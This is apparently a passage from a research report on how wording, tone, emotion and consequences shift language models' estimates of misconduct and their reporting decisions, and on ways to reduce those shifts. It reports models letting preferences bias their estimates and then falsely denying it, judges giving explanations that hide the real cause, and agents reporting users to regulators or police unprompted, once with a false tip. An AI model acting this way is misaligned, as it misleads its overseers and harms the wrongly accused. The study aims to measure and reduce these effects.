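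In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that fine-tuning and later training can improve or worsen how a model uses what it has learned. The models had to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers could use the models' internal states to tell the two kinds of text apart, but the models' own answers distinguished them poorly, and the additional training lowered the models' d′ by a further 0.34 on average. The same kind of training improved answers about whether negated statements were true.

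Laubrock also told the models how common AI-written texts were. Raising a base rate from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by 4, so an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by 1.39. Pretrained models generally adjusted too little, and most of the further-trained models adjusted too much. If the same happens with wording, a model could be right to treat "covered up" as evidence of wrongdoing but still raise its estimate too much.

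Training may also make a model less responsive to emotive wording. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), emphasizing the patient's agony in a case about assisted death changed people's judgments but not most models'. The paper suggests that safety training had fixed the models' answers on that subject in place. In a case about banning a controversial social media user, however, mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" reversed the preference of some GPT-4 and Claude models. A model that doesn't respond to emotional language on one topic may therefore still respond to it on another.

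### Estimates that follow their consequences

An estimate can also shift because of what will happen if it is high or low. In the giraffe-spot experiment by Betley and colleagues, which also covered eight other quantities, the threshold for the donation was the model's own median estimate when the prompt did not mention a donation. An unaffected model should therefore land on the good side, the one that helps the good cause, half of the time. Betley and colleagues defined

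bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5).

The bias was about 0.8 in Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so about 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. In GPT-5.6 the bias was 0.16, and 58% of estimates favoured the good cause. The experiment tested only models, so it does not show whether people would be less biased.

In another test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google. Some models took the question to be partly about the company, which would justify a different answer. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic when the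 user asked whether any company would achieve human-level AI with language models and mentioned Anthropic only by quoting a tweet that tagged it.

These results don't rank models fairly. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse. A model could also show low bias because it has only a weak preference between the outcomes, not because it keeps its preferences out of its estimates. Betley and colleagues use "values" to mean the preferences they infer from a model's answers and behaviour.

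The consequences of an accusation can also favour either a high or a low estimate. A high estimate could lead to the recall of a dangerous brake or the dismissal of an innocent manager. The phrase "covered up" might make a model give more weight to the danger, although the study did not test loaded wording. A researcher could test whether values affect estimates of wrongdoing by keeping the account the same and changing only the stated consequence of a high estimate. The model's estimate should be the same whether the prompt mentions a recall or a dismissal.

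### Reporting an emotion first

Emotion can also affect a decision when the model itself reports the emotion. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can then give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's points to zero. The study compared people with four models, which played as thousands of simulated participants. In one condition, the observer rated how pleasant and how intense their emotion was before deciding. In the other, the observer decided without being asked about emotions.

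Reporting an emotion made both people and models punish more. The increase was larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. Models also punished more often than people overall, and the cost affected their decisions less. Most models began to punish heavily as soon as the division changed from 15–15 to 16–14, whereas people punished more as the division became more unequal.

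Liu and colleagues gave some people a maths problem on the same kind of grid, instead of asking them to report an emotion, to check whether any extra question would have the same effect. People punished more after reporting an emotion than after doing the maths. Liu and colleagues report this comparison only for people, so the evidence that emotion itself caused the increase is weaker for models.

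Liu and colleagues suggest that an emotion-like state inside the model guides its decision. A simpler explanation is that the rating becomes part of the text, and a model that has just reported a strongly unpleasant emotion may punish because that is the most natural continuation. In either case, asking a model how a complaint makes it feel before asking for its judgment could make the judgment harsher. The game measured punishment, and every observer knew how the points had been divided, so it did not test whether emotion makes a model surer that misconduct took place.

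### Explanations that leave out the cause

A model's explanation is a poor guide to which of these causes produced the shift. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by asking them to choose the better of two answers or stories and briefly explain why. Each text had an invented label, such as a date or the kind of author. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950, but in 42 when the labels were swapped. Both models cited qualities such as clarity and completeness in their explanations and never mentioned the labels.

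*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of six judge models, had similar results. Swapping the dates on two stories changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first one by 71 percentage points, though the model never mentioned the dates. Models that did mention the dates were still affected by them. On factual questions, Gemma-3-27B mentioned them in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

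These labels are not loaded words, and some may be informative. A 2025 answer to a science question could well be better than one from 1950, but a reader of the explanation would still want to know that the date had affected the choice.

Models can also deny an influence, and repeated runs can show at least how many of these denials are false. Suppose 90 of 100 estimates favor the good cause, when 50 would without the donation. If biased runs always favor it and the rest split evenly, 80 runs must be biased, because the other 20 would add only 10 favorable estimates. If the model admits the bias, mentions it or says nothing about it in only 30 of the 90 favorable runs, it denies the bias in the other 60. At most 10 of those runs are unbiased, so at least 50 denials are false. Betley and colleagues used this method and found that false denials accounted for a large share of the bias in Claude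 models, while Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often admitted taking the donation into account.

Reading more of a model's reasoning does not necessarily help readers see what influenced its answer. Developers often show users only a summary of the reasoning. When Betley and colleagues examined the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, it almost never mentioned the donation's influence. The summaries were less misleading, partly because they sometimes omitted the model's claims to be honest.

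*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for a judge model's tendency to give plausible reasons that did not cause its decision. It proposes changing an irrelevant cue while keeping the evidence the same, and checking whether the decision and the explanation both stay the same. Suppose the model gives 20% for the "left out" version of the brake manager prompt and 30% for the "covered up" version, with the same explanation both times, that the report omitted a failed test. That reason is true, but it applies equally to both versions, so it cannot account for the 10-point difference.

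## From a shifted estimate to a decision to report

A system that reports misconduct needs a threshold, the probability of wrongdoing at or above which it sends a report. Suppose a company's system reports any manager whose estimated probability of wrongdoing is at least 90%, and the phrase "covered up" raises the log-odds of its estimates by 0.6, which multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.82. A manager at 85% with neutral wording has odds of 5.7 to 1. "Covered up" raises the odds to 10.3 to 1, or 91%, so the system reports the manager. A manager at 50% moves further in percentage points, to 65%, but the system still doesn't report them.

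A 90% threshold corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Because the phrase multiplies the odds by 1.82, a neutral estimate with odds of 4.9 to 1, or about 83%, is enough to reach it. The phrase therefore triggers a report when the neutral estimate is between about 83% and 90%, and doesn't change the decision otherwise. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold to about 83% for accounts that contain the phrase.

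A threshold also expresses how bad a wrong report is compared with a missed case. If a wrong report costs W and a missed case costs M, reporting has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p / (1 − p) > W / M.

A company that sets the threshold at 90% therefore treats a wrong report as nine times as bad as a missed case. When "covered up" appears in an account, the company hasn't changed its policy, but its system behaves as if a wrong report were about five times as bad.

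A lower threshold can put more cases at risk. If a system sends everything above 50% to a human investigator, the same wording changes the outcome for cases whose estimates under neutral wording are between about 35% and 50%, a range twice as wide.

The format of a question can also push an estimate across a threshold. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes a case in which the model Jev gave probabilities 13 points apart for the same question in two formats, one below a 90% threshold for acting and one above it. The correct probability was about 69%, so acting had an expected loss of 0.31, compared with 0.10 for deferring. Chen and Li picked the case to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often this happens.

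### How many of the extra reports are wrong

The number of additional wrong reports is the number of loaded accounts with neutral estimates between 83% and 90%, multiplied by the share of those accounts that concern innocent people. The table uses invented figures.

| Situation | Loaded accounts between 83% and 90% | Share innocent | Additional wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few borderline cases | 20 | 13% | about 3 |
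| Many borderline cases | 200 | 13% | 26 |
| Many borderline cases, overconfident model | 200 | 40% | 80 |

The first two rows are for a model whose neutral estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 87% of the people it puts at 87% are guilty. If accusers use the phrase equally often about guilty and innocent people, then between 10% and 17% of the additional reports must be about innocent people. Under these conditions, a shift of 0.6 does limited harm per report, and the total harm depends mainly on the number of borderline cases.

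However, accusers may not use the phrase equally often about guilty and innocent people. Of the 200 people in the second row, 174 are guilty and 26 are innocent. If accusers wrote "covered up" about all the innocent people but only half of the guilty ones, the phrase would trigger 113 reports, and 23% of them would be wrong. If they instead used it 1.82 times as often about guilty people as about innocent ones, a shift of 0.6 would be correct, and the additional reports would meet the company's 90% standard.

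The effect of wording on reports also depends on how a model writes numbers. Aggarwal (2026) notes in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* that written probabilities tend to take a few round values. If a model writes only multiples of five, 85% is the only neutral estimate that the phrase can push across the threshold. Wording could then affect hardly any of a company's reports or a great many, depending on how often its model writes "85%".

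Softer wording causes the opposite mistake. A euphemism that lowers the log-odds by 0.6 prevents reports about people whose estimated probability of guilt would be between 90% and about 94% under neutral wording. If the estimates under neutral wording are calibrated and the euphemism carries no information, more than nine in ten of these people are guilty.

Wrong reports harm the accused and waste the time of the people who receive them. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, so loaded wording was not the cause. The police responded that such cases involve "real victims" and "grieving families".

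### When confident judgments change too

In the example, a manager with a 50% estimate of wrongdoing is safe from being reported because the shift is small. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested whether irrelevant cues mainly affect uncertain judgments. They used eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Software can compare these probabilities directly with a threshold. The models judged which of two answers to a question was better, and the researchers added cues such as an invented citation or a claim that most people preferred one answer.

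For most cues, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 60% flipped, compared with 3% of those above 90%. Each additional 10 points of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip.

Under four kinds of cue, including emotional tone, the typical model kept its verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts while its probability moved by more than 10 points. Such a move can still trigger a report if it raises the probability above 90%.

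Emotional tone also flipped confident verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the answers in four tones without changing their conclusions. One angry answer about the price of two cars began "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" When the better answer had an emotional tone, the typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. An emotional tone on the worse answer made almost no difference, because it counted against an answer the models already rejected.

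The table shows how many verdicts changed when the better answer had each tone. The figures are medians and include the few changes that would have happened by chance.

| Tone of the better answer | Eight typed decision models | Five language models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 33% | 44% |
| Angry | 62% | 80% |
| Sad | 69% | 75% |
| Fearful | 73% | 76% |

The 2026 language models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were no less sensitive to tone than those of 2024. Tone lowered the newer models' median accuracy from 97% to 30%, compared with a fall from 99% to 38% for GPT-4o and only from 87% to 71% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The order of the two answers strongly affected both older models but had almost no effect on the newer ones.

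The judges in these experiments chose between two answers rather than assessing misconduct. The possible loss of clarity in the rewrites is a serious problem here because both answers to each question were correct and differed in quality mainly in how clear they were. A judge may therefore have been right to switch away from an answer that the rewrite had made less clear.

One further result is harder to explain by clarity alone. When Lukassen and colleagues asked the typed decision models about six criteria separately, emotional tone lowered an answer's probability of winning on accuracy by 25 points, almost as much as on helpfulness (26 points). An angry tone may make an answer less helpful, but it doesn't make the answer less accurate. Unless the rewrites introduced errors, the models' bias against the tone affected their judgments of accuracy.

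Good calibration gave no protection against the effect of wording. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which uses "System 1 models" to mean typed decision models, calls calibrated probabilities "a prerequisite for sound automated decision-making at scale". Without them, a 90% threshold does not correspond to a 90% chance of guilt, but they are not sufficient. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a 90% probability of guilt, and 900 of them are guilty. The model looks perfectly calibrated. But if half the accounts are neutrally worded and half are loaded, 475 of the 500 people in the neutral group could be guilty, compared with 425 of the 500 in the loaded group. The true shares would then be 95% and 85%, and three-quarters of the innocent people would be in the loaded group.

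In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the confidence of Cloudflare's model Clef differed from its accuracy by an average of only 2 percentage points on the original questions. Its accuracy still fell to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone. Across all eight models, those with better calibration were not consistently less biased.

### When the model applies the threshold itself

Software can apply a 90% threshold to a model's estimate exactly. If a company instead writes "report only if you are at least 90% sure" in a prompt and lets the model decide, the model may apply a different threshold or none.

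*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether small open models follow a stated probability threshold when deciding to give or withhold an answer. The prompt also stated the probability that the answer was correct, so the models only had to compare two numbers. Even so, when the stated threshold rose by 40 percentage points, the threshold that the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models actually applied rose by only 7 to 31 points, and in the Tulu 3 models it fell. Some of the models also relied on their own view of the answer instead of the stated probability. The models followed the threshold better when the prompt contained only the numbers, without a question or answer.

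In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for probabilities and decisions about the same cases, using 16 prompts for each case. In one set, the models read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a secret enemy among them, and decided whether to vote a player out. Other sets concerned tests for kidney disease and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of a model's answers predicted most of its other answers well. These models' decisions came close to following a threshold, while weaker models' decisions were much noisier.

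Smolin and Wilder describe such decisions with a formula. For a decision to report, it is

log-odds of reporting = α + β × (log-odds of the estimate − log-odds of the threshold).

A large β means the model applies the threshold strictly, while a small β means it sometimes reports below the threshold and sometimes stays silent above it. The table uses invented values (α = 0, β = 3) to show the effect of a wording shift of 0.6 when the threshold is 90%.

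| Neutral estimate | Loaded estimate | Chance of a report, neutral | Chance of a report, loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 81% | 1.7% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 91% | 20% | 60% |
| 95% | 97% | 90% | 98% |

With a strict threshold, the wording would have affected only the manager at 85%. Here it also makes a report more than five times as likely for a manager at 70%. Weak suspicions usually far outnumber strong ones, so these small increases could add up to more wrong reports than the borderline cases cause.

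A model's decision can also depend on something its stated probability does not capture. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared the two in simplified medical diagnoses. The stated probabilities imperfectly summarized the information reflected in the decisions, although the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

Aggarwal found a much larger gap. Aggarwal asked twelve models questions that nobody could answer reliably, such as whether an asset's price would be higher on a later date. The models could make a forecast, search for more information or decline. They made a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators, but their stated probabilities barely changed. In a further experiment, panels of invented figures had about the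 same effect as real ones. The effect was concentrated in three models, and four never made a forecast, whatever the panel contained.

The task was forecasting, and the panel is not an example of loaded wording. But if loaded wording in a complaint about the brake manager had a similar effect, a researcher who recorded only estimates of wrongdoing would find no shift and miss a large rise in reports. A study of reporting therefore needs to record both the estimate and the decision to report.

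### Who chooses the words

The accuser usually writes the first account and can choose words that push a case over the threshold. An accuser with access to the same model could write several versions of a complaint, get an estimate for each and send the one with the highest. Even if each word choice has a small effect, the version the accuser sends will combine the most damaging ones. An openly furious letter may be a poor strategy, though, because it would make a model trust the accuser less if the results of Lukassen and colleagues carry over to accusations.

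The accused can respond with softer words. If the accuser's "covered up" raises the log-odds of wrongdoing by 0.6 and the manager's statement that the report "focused on the successful tests" lowers them by 0.6, the two effects might cancel. But a system that scans complaints may never receive the manager's version, and one that searches company records may receive only that version. The person whose words reach the model first therefore has an advantage unrelated to the evidence.

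An agent that searches records also chooses the words it uses to summarise what it found. The blogger Simon Willison published a model's report to a regulator about a staged case at a drug company. Two of its headings were "concealed adverse events" and "hidden patient deaths". The first covered the gap between at least 102 serious adverse events in internal documents and 15 in the company's submission. The strong words had support here, because the documents also included an executive's order to delete data and backdate the records of who had changed it.

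The risk is double counting, as with the judge who counted the manager's email twice. Suppose an agent reads the brake manager's files, estimates an 85% probability of wrongdoing and writes "covered up" in its summary. A second model starts from that estimate and adds 0.6 to the log-odds because of the phrase, which raises the probability to 91% and triggers a report. A third model that does the same reaches 95%, although neither model has seen any new evidence.

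### Agents that report without being asked

Some agents report misconduct without being asked to look for it. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) gave agents ordinary tasks and tools in varied, realistic scenarios with staged misconduct. They measured how often an agent disclosed its suspicions to an outside party, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rates differed widely between model families. A system prompt that encouraged the agent to act morally raised them substantially. Agents reported less often when the task was more complex, and when they had more tools and a detailed workflow.

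As with the system prompts that made models refuse more requests, the moral prompt may have made the agent stricter without making it more suspicious. The prompt changed the agent's instructions, not the description of the misconduct, and the experiment measured what the agent did. An agent that is 85% sure of misconduct will start reporting if the prompt lowers its threshold from 90% to 80%, even if its estimate doesn't change. The effects of workload and workflow also suggest that reporting can change for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

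A researcher could separate the two explanations by stopping the agent just before it acts and asking a copy of it for the probability of misconduct. If the moral prompt raises the number of reports but not the probability, it has changed the threshold for reporting. The same test would work for the phrase "covered up" in the files the agent reads.

In October 2025, Anthropic studied several causes of reporting with Petri, a tool in which one model stages scenarios for another and a judge model scores the result. The agents had routine tasks, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and came across signs of wrongdoing deep in the files. For most of the seven models compared, reporting scores fell most when the system prompt no longer gave the agent freedom to act on its own. In the original scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, about 0.8 out of 1, and GPT-5 had the lowest,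 about 0.25. Without that freedom, GPT-5's score fell below 0.05.

Removing the agent's freedom often reduced reporting more than making the company's conduct harmless did. Models sometimes tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that they were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. Words such as "dumping" may help evoke that story, but the scenarios also contained other elements of a scandal, and Anthropic did not vary the wording separately.

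*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used a simpler experiment in which the facts were not in doubt. It gave six models short descriptions of someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crime had four levels of severity, and the offender ranged from a stranger to a family member. Each description ended with one of three questions, "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" This produced 1,296 prompts.

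On average, the models answered "yes" more than 90% of the time when asked whether reporting a crime was right or whether they would report it, but only about half the time when asked whether people do report it. For example, o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend for burglary but that people don't do so. Across all three questions, the models were more likely to answer "yes" for serious crimes and less likely when the offender was close to the witness.

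The witness saw the crime in every version, so a closer relationship did not make the crime less certain, but it still changed the models' answers about reporting. A change in reporting is therefore not enough to show that an estimate of wrongdoing has changed. The third question is also only about what a model would do, and an agent with a task to finish and access to email may act differently.

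## Ways to reduce the effect

A good method for countering loaded wording reduces the part of the shift in a model's estimate that the wording doesn't justify. It also keeps the model responsive to the facts, including any allegation of intent by someone in a position to know. The studies below measured correct answers, verdicts, choices or remedies for complaints. None tested a method's effect on a model's estimate of the probability that misconduct occurred.

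### Rewriting the account in neutral words

An obvious remedy is to have one model rewrite a complaint in plain language before another judges it. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) tried this with mathematics and science questions, where errors are easy to count. They trained a model to rewrite 900 problems in six emotional tones without changing any quantity. In one rewritten problem, a man drives west for "a disgusting 5 hours" and back east for "another revolting 8 hours". A small model that had solved the original problem answered this version with the total distance driven instead of the distance from home. Across 18 models, emotional rewriting typically lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, while unemotional paraphrases made no consistent difference.

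The researchers then used a model that never saw the originals to rewrite the emotional versions in neutral language. This corrected 70% of the answers that the emotional wording had made wrong. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because a model that can usually solve a problem will often succeed on a second attempt anyway. Average accuracy is a fairer measure. On school mathematics, the open models scored 78.6% on the originals, 73.5% on the emotional versions and 77.4% on the neutral rewrites, so rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the loss. A group of stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, scored 96.5%, 94.2% and 95.0% respectively, a recovery of about a third.

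Unlike the tone of a mathematics problem, the tone of a complaint can carry information. In October 2026, Priest ran the best-controlled test of rewriting on real complaints, using complaints about banks from a public US database. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, covering every combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Three systems (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, which returns a probability for each option) then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and a payment. The main test used 72,000 rewrites of 1,000 new complaints.

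Complaints written in the styles of older, college-educated and higher-status people received slightly more generous remedies. Rates of receiving money differed by at most 0.5 percentage points between groups. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 3.8% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% for Jev. The group differences can be smaller because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For example, if changing the style gains money for 20 complainants in 1,000 and loses it for 20 others, 4% of the decisions change but the group gap is zero.

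Some of these disagreements are probably noise. GPT-4o-mini gave identical texts a different remedy 2.8% of the time on a later day, counting all three remedies. In Jev's case, Priest could estimate where the variation in the probability of a payment came from:

- 47% came from which of the two models had written the rewrite.
- 39% came mostly from the particular wording of each rewrite.
- 12% came from the order of the options and from noise.
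- 1.6% came from effects of the 36 styles that appeared with both rewriting models.

The first figure is a reason to be cautious about rewriting as a remedy, since the choice of rewriting model can affect the decision far more than the complainant's style does.

Priest's positive controls showed that the systems responded to the facts. The difference between a complaint with a documented bank error and one where the customer was at fault was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. These ratios use the group gaps, where changes in opposite directions cancel out, so they don't mean that wording matters 49 times less than facts in any one case.

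Priest took 500 of the complaints, each written in 36 styles, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every version in plain, polite English with the events in order. With remedies for the complaints scored from 0 to 2, the gap in GPT-4o-mini's decisions between college and high-school styles fell from 0.031 to 0.002 (94%), and the gap between high and low status from 0.024 to 0.003 (87%). The systems' sensitivity to relevant facts hardly changed. A repeat on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm the two reductions.

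Jev had slightly favoured older and college-educated styles, but the same rewriting made it favour younger and high-school styles by almost as much. The rewriting didn't reliably make individual decisions steadier in either system. Priest suggests this is because a standard version is itself another paraphrase, with its own accidental effects.

The audit's styles differed in age, place, education and status, not moral charge, so it doesn't show that rewriting removes the effect of "covered up". The rewriting model also had instructions not to "soften or strengthen any fact" and to keep the strength of every allegation. If it followed them, it would have to preserve the claim that the brake manager hid the test deliberately. This is right if the writer has grounds for the claim, but much of the wording's effect on the estimate could remain.

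### What a neutral rewrite can delete

If the rewriting model changes "covered up" to "left out", it deletes the allegation of intent. A judge would then give a lower estimate of wrongdoing, even if the writer had seen an email proving that the manager meant to hide the test. Models tend to soften harsh language without being asked, which makes this error more likely.

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, asked GPT-4o-mini only to paraphrase thousands of sentences containing slurs, insults and other informal or vulgar expressions. Language experts then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases on four levels, from polite to taboo, without knowing which was which. Of the taboo sentences, 15.6% stayed taboo and 51.6% became informal, and the average drop was 1.7 levels. Of the sentences with derogatory language, 58.9% became informal or polite.

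Much of what the model removed was offensive vocabulary, which an account of fraud may not contain. In a harassment complaint, however, the slur may itself be the misconduct. Priest used the same model to standardise the complaints but explicitly told it to preserve the facts, so it may have softened them less.

Priest's fact audit gives some idea of how well those instructions worked. At least one of the two checkers described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, found an important factual change in 6.5% of the standardised texts, compared with 13.2% of the rewrites in the 36 styles. Both checkers found one in only 0.2% of the standardised texts and 1.8% of the rewrites in the 36 styles. The two models caught 98% or more of the deliberate changes to who was at fault, but they seldom agreed about which ordinary rewrites had changed a fact (κ = 0.16), so they were much less reliable on subtle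 changes than on large ones. In the 36 styles, the changes they found often concerned certainty or responsibility, which matter a great deal in an accusation.

Factual changes in the rewrites don't explain most of the unstable decisions. In the 40 complaints that Priest audited in every style, GPT-4o-mini's disagreements about money were still 94% as frequent as before when Priest excluded the rewrites with suspected factual changes.

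Automatic checks can miss a deleted motive. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that replaces sensational words with neutral ones. It compares the meaning of the two texts numerically and uses another model to check whether the rewrite contradicts the original. Changing "the manager covered up the test" to "the manager left the test out" removes the intention, but the rewrite still follows from the original, so there is no contradiction to detect. A better check also tests whether everything in the original follows from the rewrite, which is not true in this example.

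Anger and distress may matter too, even when they aren't evidence of misconduct. Priest points out that distress can show that a customer is vulnerable and that the firm has a duty to treat them with care, and recommends keeping the original text for the record and for human review.

### Extracting a list of facts first

A model can reduce a complaint to a list of who did what instead of rewriting it. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested this on criminal cases. The descriptions of facts in court judgments usually present the prosecution's side, so a model that treats them as neutral may predict guilt too readily. Their method extracts the accused, the victim, the act and the accused's state of mind.

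The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B on a set of cases where the innocent ones are artificial variants of real cases. The last two columns give discrimination (d′) and strictness (c), calculated with the earlier formulas. A lower c means the model convicts on less evidence.

| Set-up | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 30% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
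| List of facts | 78% | 56% | 0.63 | −0.47 |
| List of facts and three legal questions | 96% | 53% | 1.68 | −0.92 |
| The same, with a defence lawyer | 66% | 11% | 1.66 | 0.41 |

The list of facts nearly doubled the share of innocent people convicted. It also helped the model tell innocent people from guilty ones, which it had been unable to do, but its larger effect was to make the model stricter. The three legal questions ask whether the act fits the definition of the crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the accused was responsible for their actions.

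In the last set-up, the model also plays a defence lawyer who objects to each of its provisional answers, and then reconsiders them. Here the lawyer made the model far less willing to convict but no better at separating the guilty from the innocent. On real judgments from South Korean courts, the lawyer made the model both less willing to convict and better at separating the two groups. The model convicted 17% of innocent people, down from 84%, and 69% of guilty people, down from 90%, which raised d′ from 0.27 to 1.45. GPT-4.1-mini benefited much less and still convicted 58% of the innocent people, down from 60%.

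Jeong and Lee didn't compare slanted descriptions with neutral ones, so their experiment measures verdicts on slanted accounts, not the effect of the wording. But it suggests why a list can fail. If a complaint uses the phrase "covered up", a model may list the manager's state of mind as "wanted to hide the test". The accuser's inference then looks like an established fact, and the judge no longer sees the emotive wording that might have prompted doubt. A safer list records who made each claim and how they could know it.

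### Averaging over several wordings

Another approach is to have the model judge several wordings of the same account and average its answers. In the invented estimates used earlier, the model gave 20% for "did not disclose", 22% for "left out" and 30% for "covered up". Averaging the log-odds gives about 24%, which is 0.22 above the first version in log-odds, compared with 0.54 for "covered up" alone. Averaging reduces the effect of the loaded phrase but can't eliminate it if any version contains the phrase. If every version contains it, averaging removes only accidental variation.

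Priest also tested rewriting each complaint in plain, formal and simple English and averaging the three answers. Compared with no rewriting, the average difference between the 36 versions of a complaint fell by 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev. Averaging any three answers would produce some of that drop. When Priest took a majority vote on whether to pay, the share of pairs with different decisions fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev.

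### Telling the model to ignore the tone

Telling a model to ignore emotive wording is the easiest remedy, but its results are the least predictable. Dokme and colleagues told eight models to ignore "emotional, dramatic, or non-functional language" in the mathematics and science questions. The loss of accuracy caused by emotional wording shrank in two models, stayed about the same in one and grew in five. It fell from 2.3 points to 0.1 in Mistral-Small-24B but rose from 2.4 to 4.9 in Qwen-2.5-3B. The warning about irrelevant context that Shaw and colleagues tried on moral questions also helped little.

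Models can also overcorrect. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models made decisions about people with and without information on race and gender. Telling the models to ignore that information moved their decisions further from the ones they made when the information was absent. Sometimes a model that had favoured a group began to disfavour it. A model that tries to compensate for the phrase "covered up" might similarly become too lenient towards the manager.

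Instructing a model to avoid a bias sometimes reduces it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) found that instructions naming and describing a specific bias raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 26B, acting as a judge, from 51% to 75% on a test of bias towards authority. On a test of bias towards long answers, the same model's accuracy rose from 76% to 92% when it criticised its own first judgment for that bias. *CogBias* (2026) found that debiasing instructions raised average accuracy by 6.6 points on questions about framing but lowered it by 11.6 points on questions about negativity bias, the tendency to give bad information too much weight. Loaded wording could involve both framing and negativity bias, so a company would have to test an instruction on its own model and the kind of complaint it handles.

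### Longer reasoning and worked examples

In the open models that Dokme and colleagues tested on school mathematics, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss from emotional wording, but only from 5.1 to 4.2 points. Shaw and colleagues found that reasoning didn't make Qwen3-4B any steadier on moral questions. A model can reason at length without questioning the premise it starts from, such as that a manager covered something up.

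Worked examples can steer a model's reasoning toward what a text describes and away from its wording. Park and colleagues showed models up to two real duties stated without words such as "must", and up to two everyday sentences that used such words but imposed no duty. They also asked the models to explain their answers. The more examples the models saw, the less often they mistook an everyday sentence for a duty. A similar prompt for misconduct could pair an innocent omission described as a "cover-up" with a deliberate one described in neutral language.

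Examples of moral reasoning can also make a model more likely to accept the user's framing of events. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), four selected examples made a model's verdicts more consistent when the order of the text changed, but raised the share of posts in which it accepted the user's framing from 5.2% to 29.0%. For a system that reads accusations, the gain in consistency would not justify that increase.

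### Considering the opposite framing

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) describes a method in which a model first answers a question and then rewrites it with the opposite framing, for example turning "Who is more rational?" into "Who is more emotional?" The model then writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly and uses it to revise its first answer. This takes four requests to the model instead of one.

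Lim and colleagues measured bias about groups such as women or disabled people. They defined

framing disparity = bias with positive framing − bias with negative framing.

On a test called BBQ, the method reduced this disparity by 92% on average across eight models, and the bias by 93%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the disparity on questions about disability went from −12.3 to 0.2. Revising the first answer without considering another framing brought it to 2.1, so revision accounted for most of the improvement in this case.

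The questions from BBQ couldn't be answered from the text, so the correct response was always "unknown". Any method that makes a model more cautious will do well on them. A model that answered "unknown" to every complaint about the manager would be perfectly stable, but its answers would be useless. On a test of harmful responses to questions about stereotypes, the disparity in Llama-3.1-8B fell by less than half, from 3.1 to 1.7.

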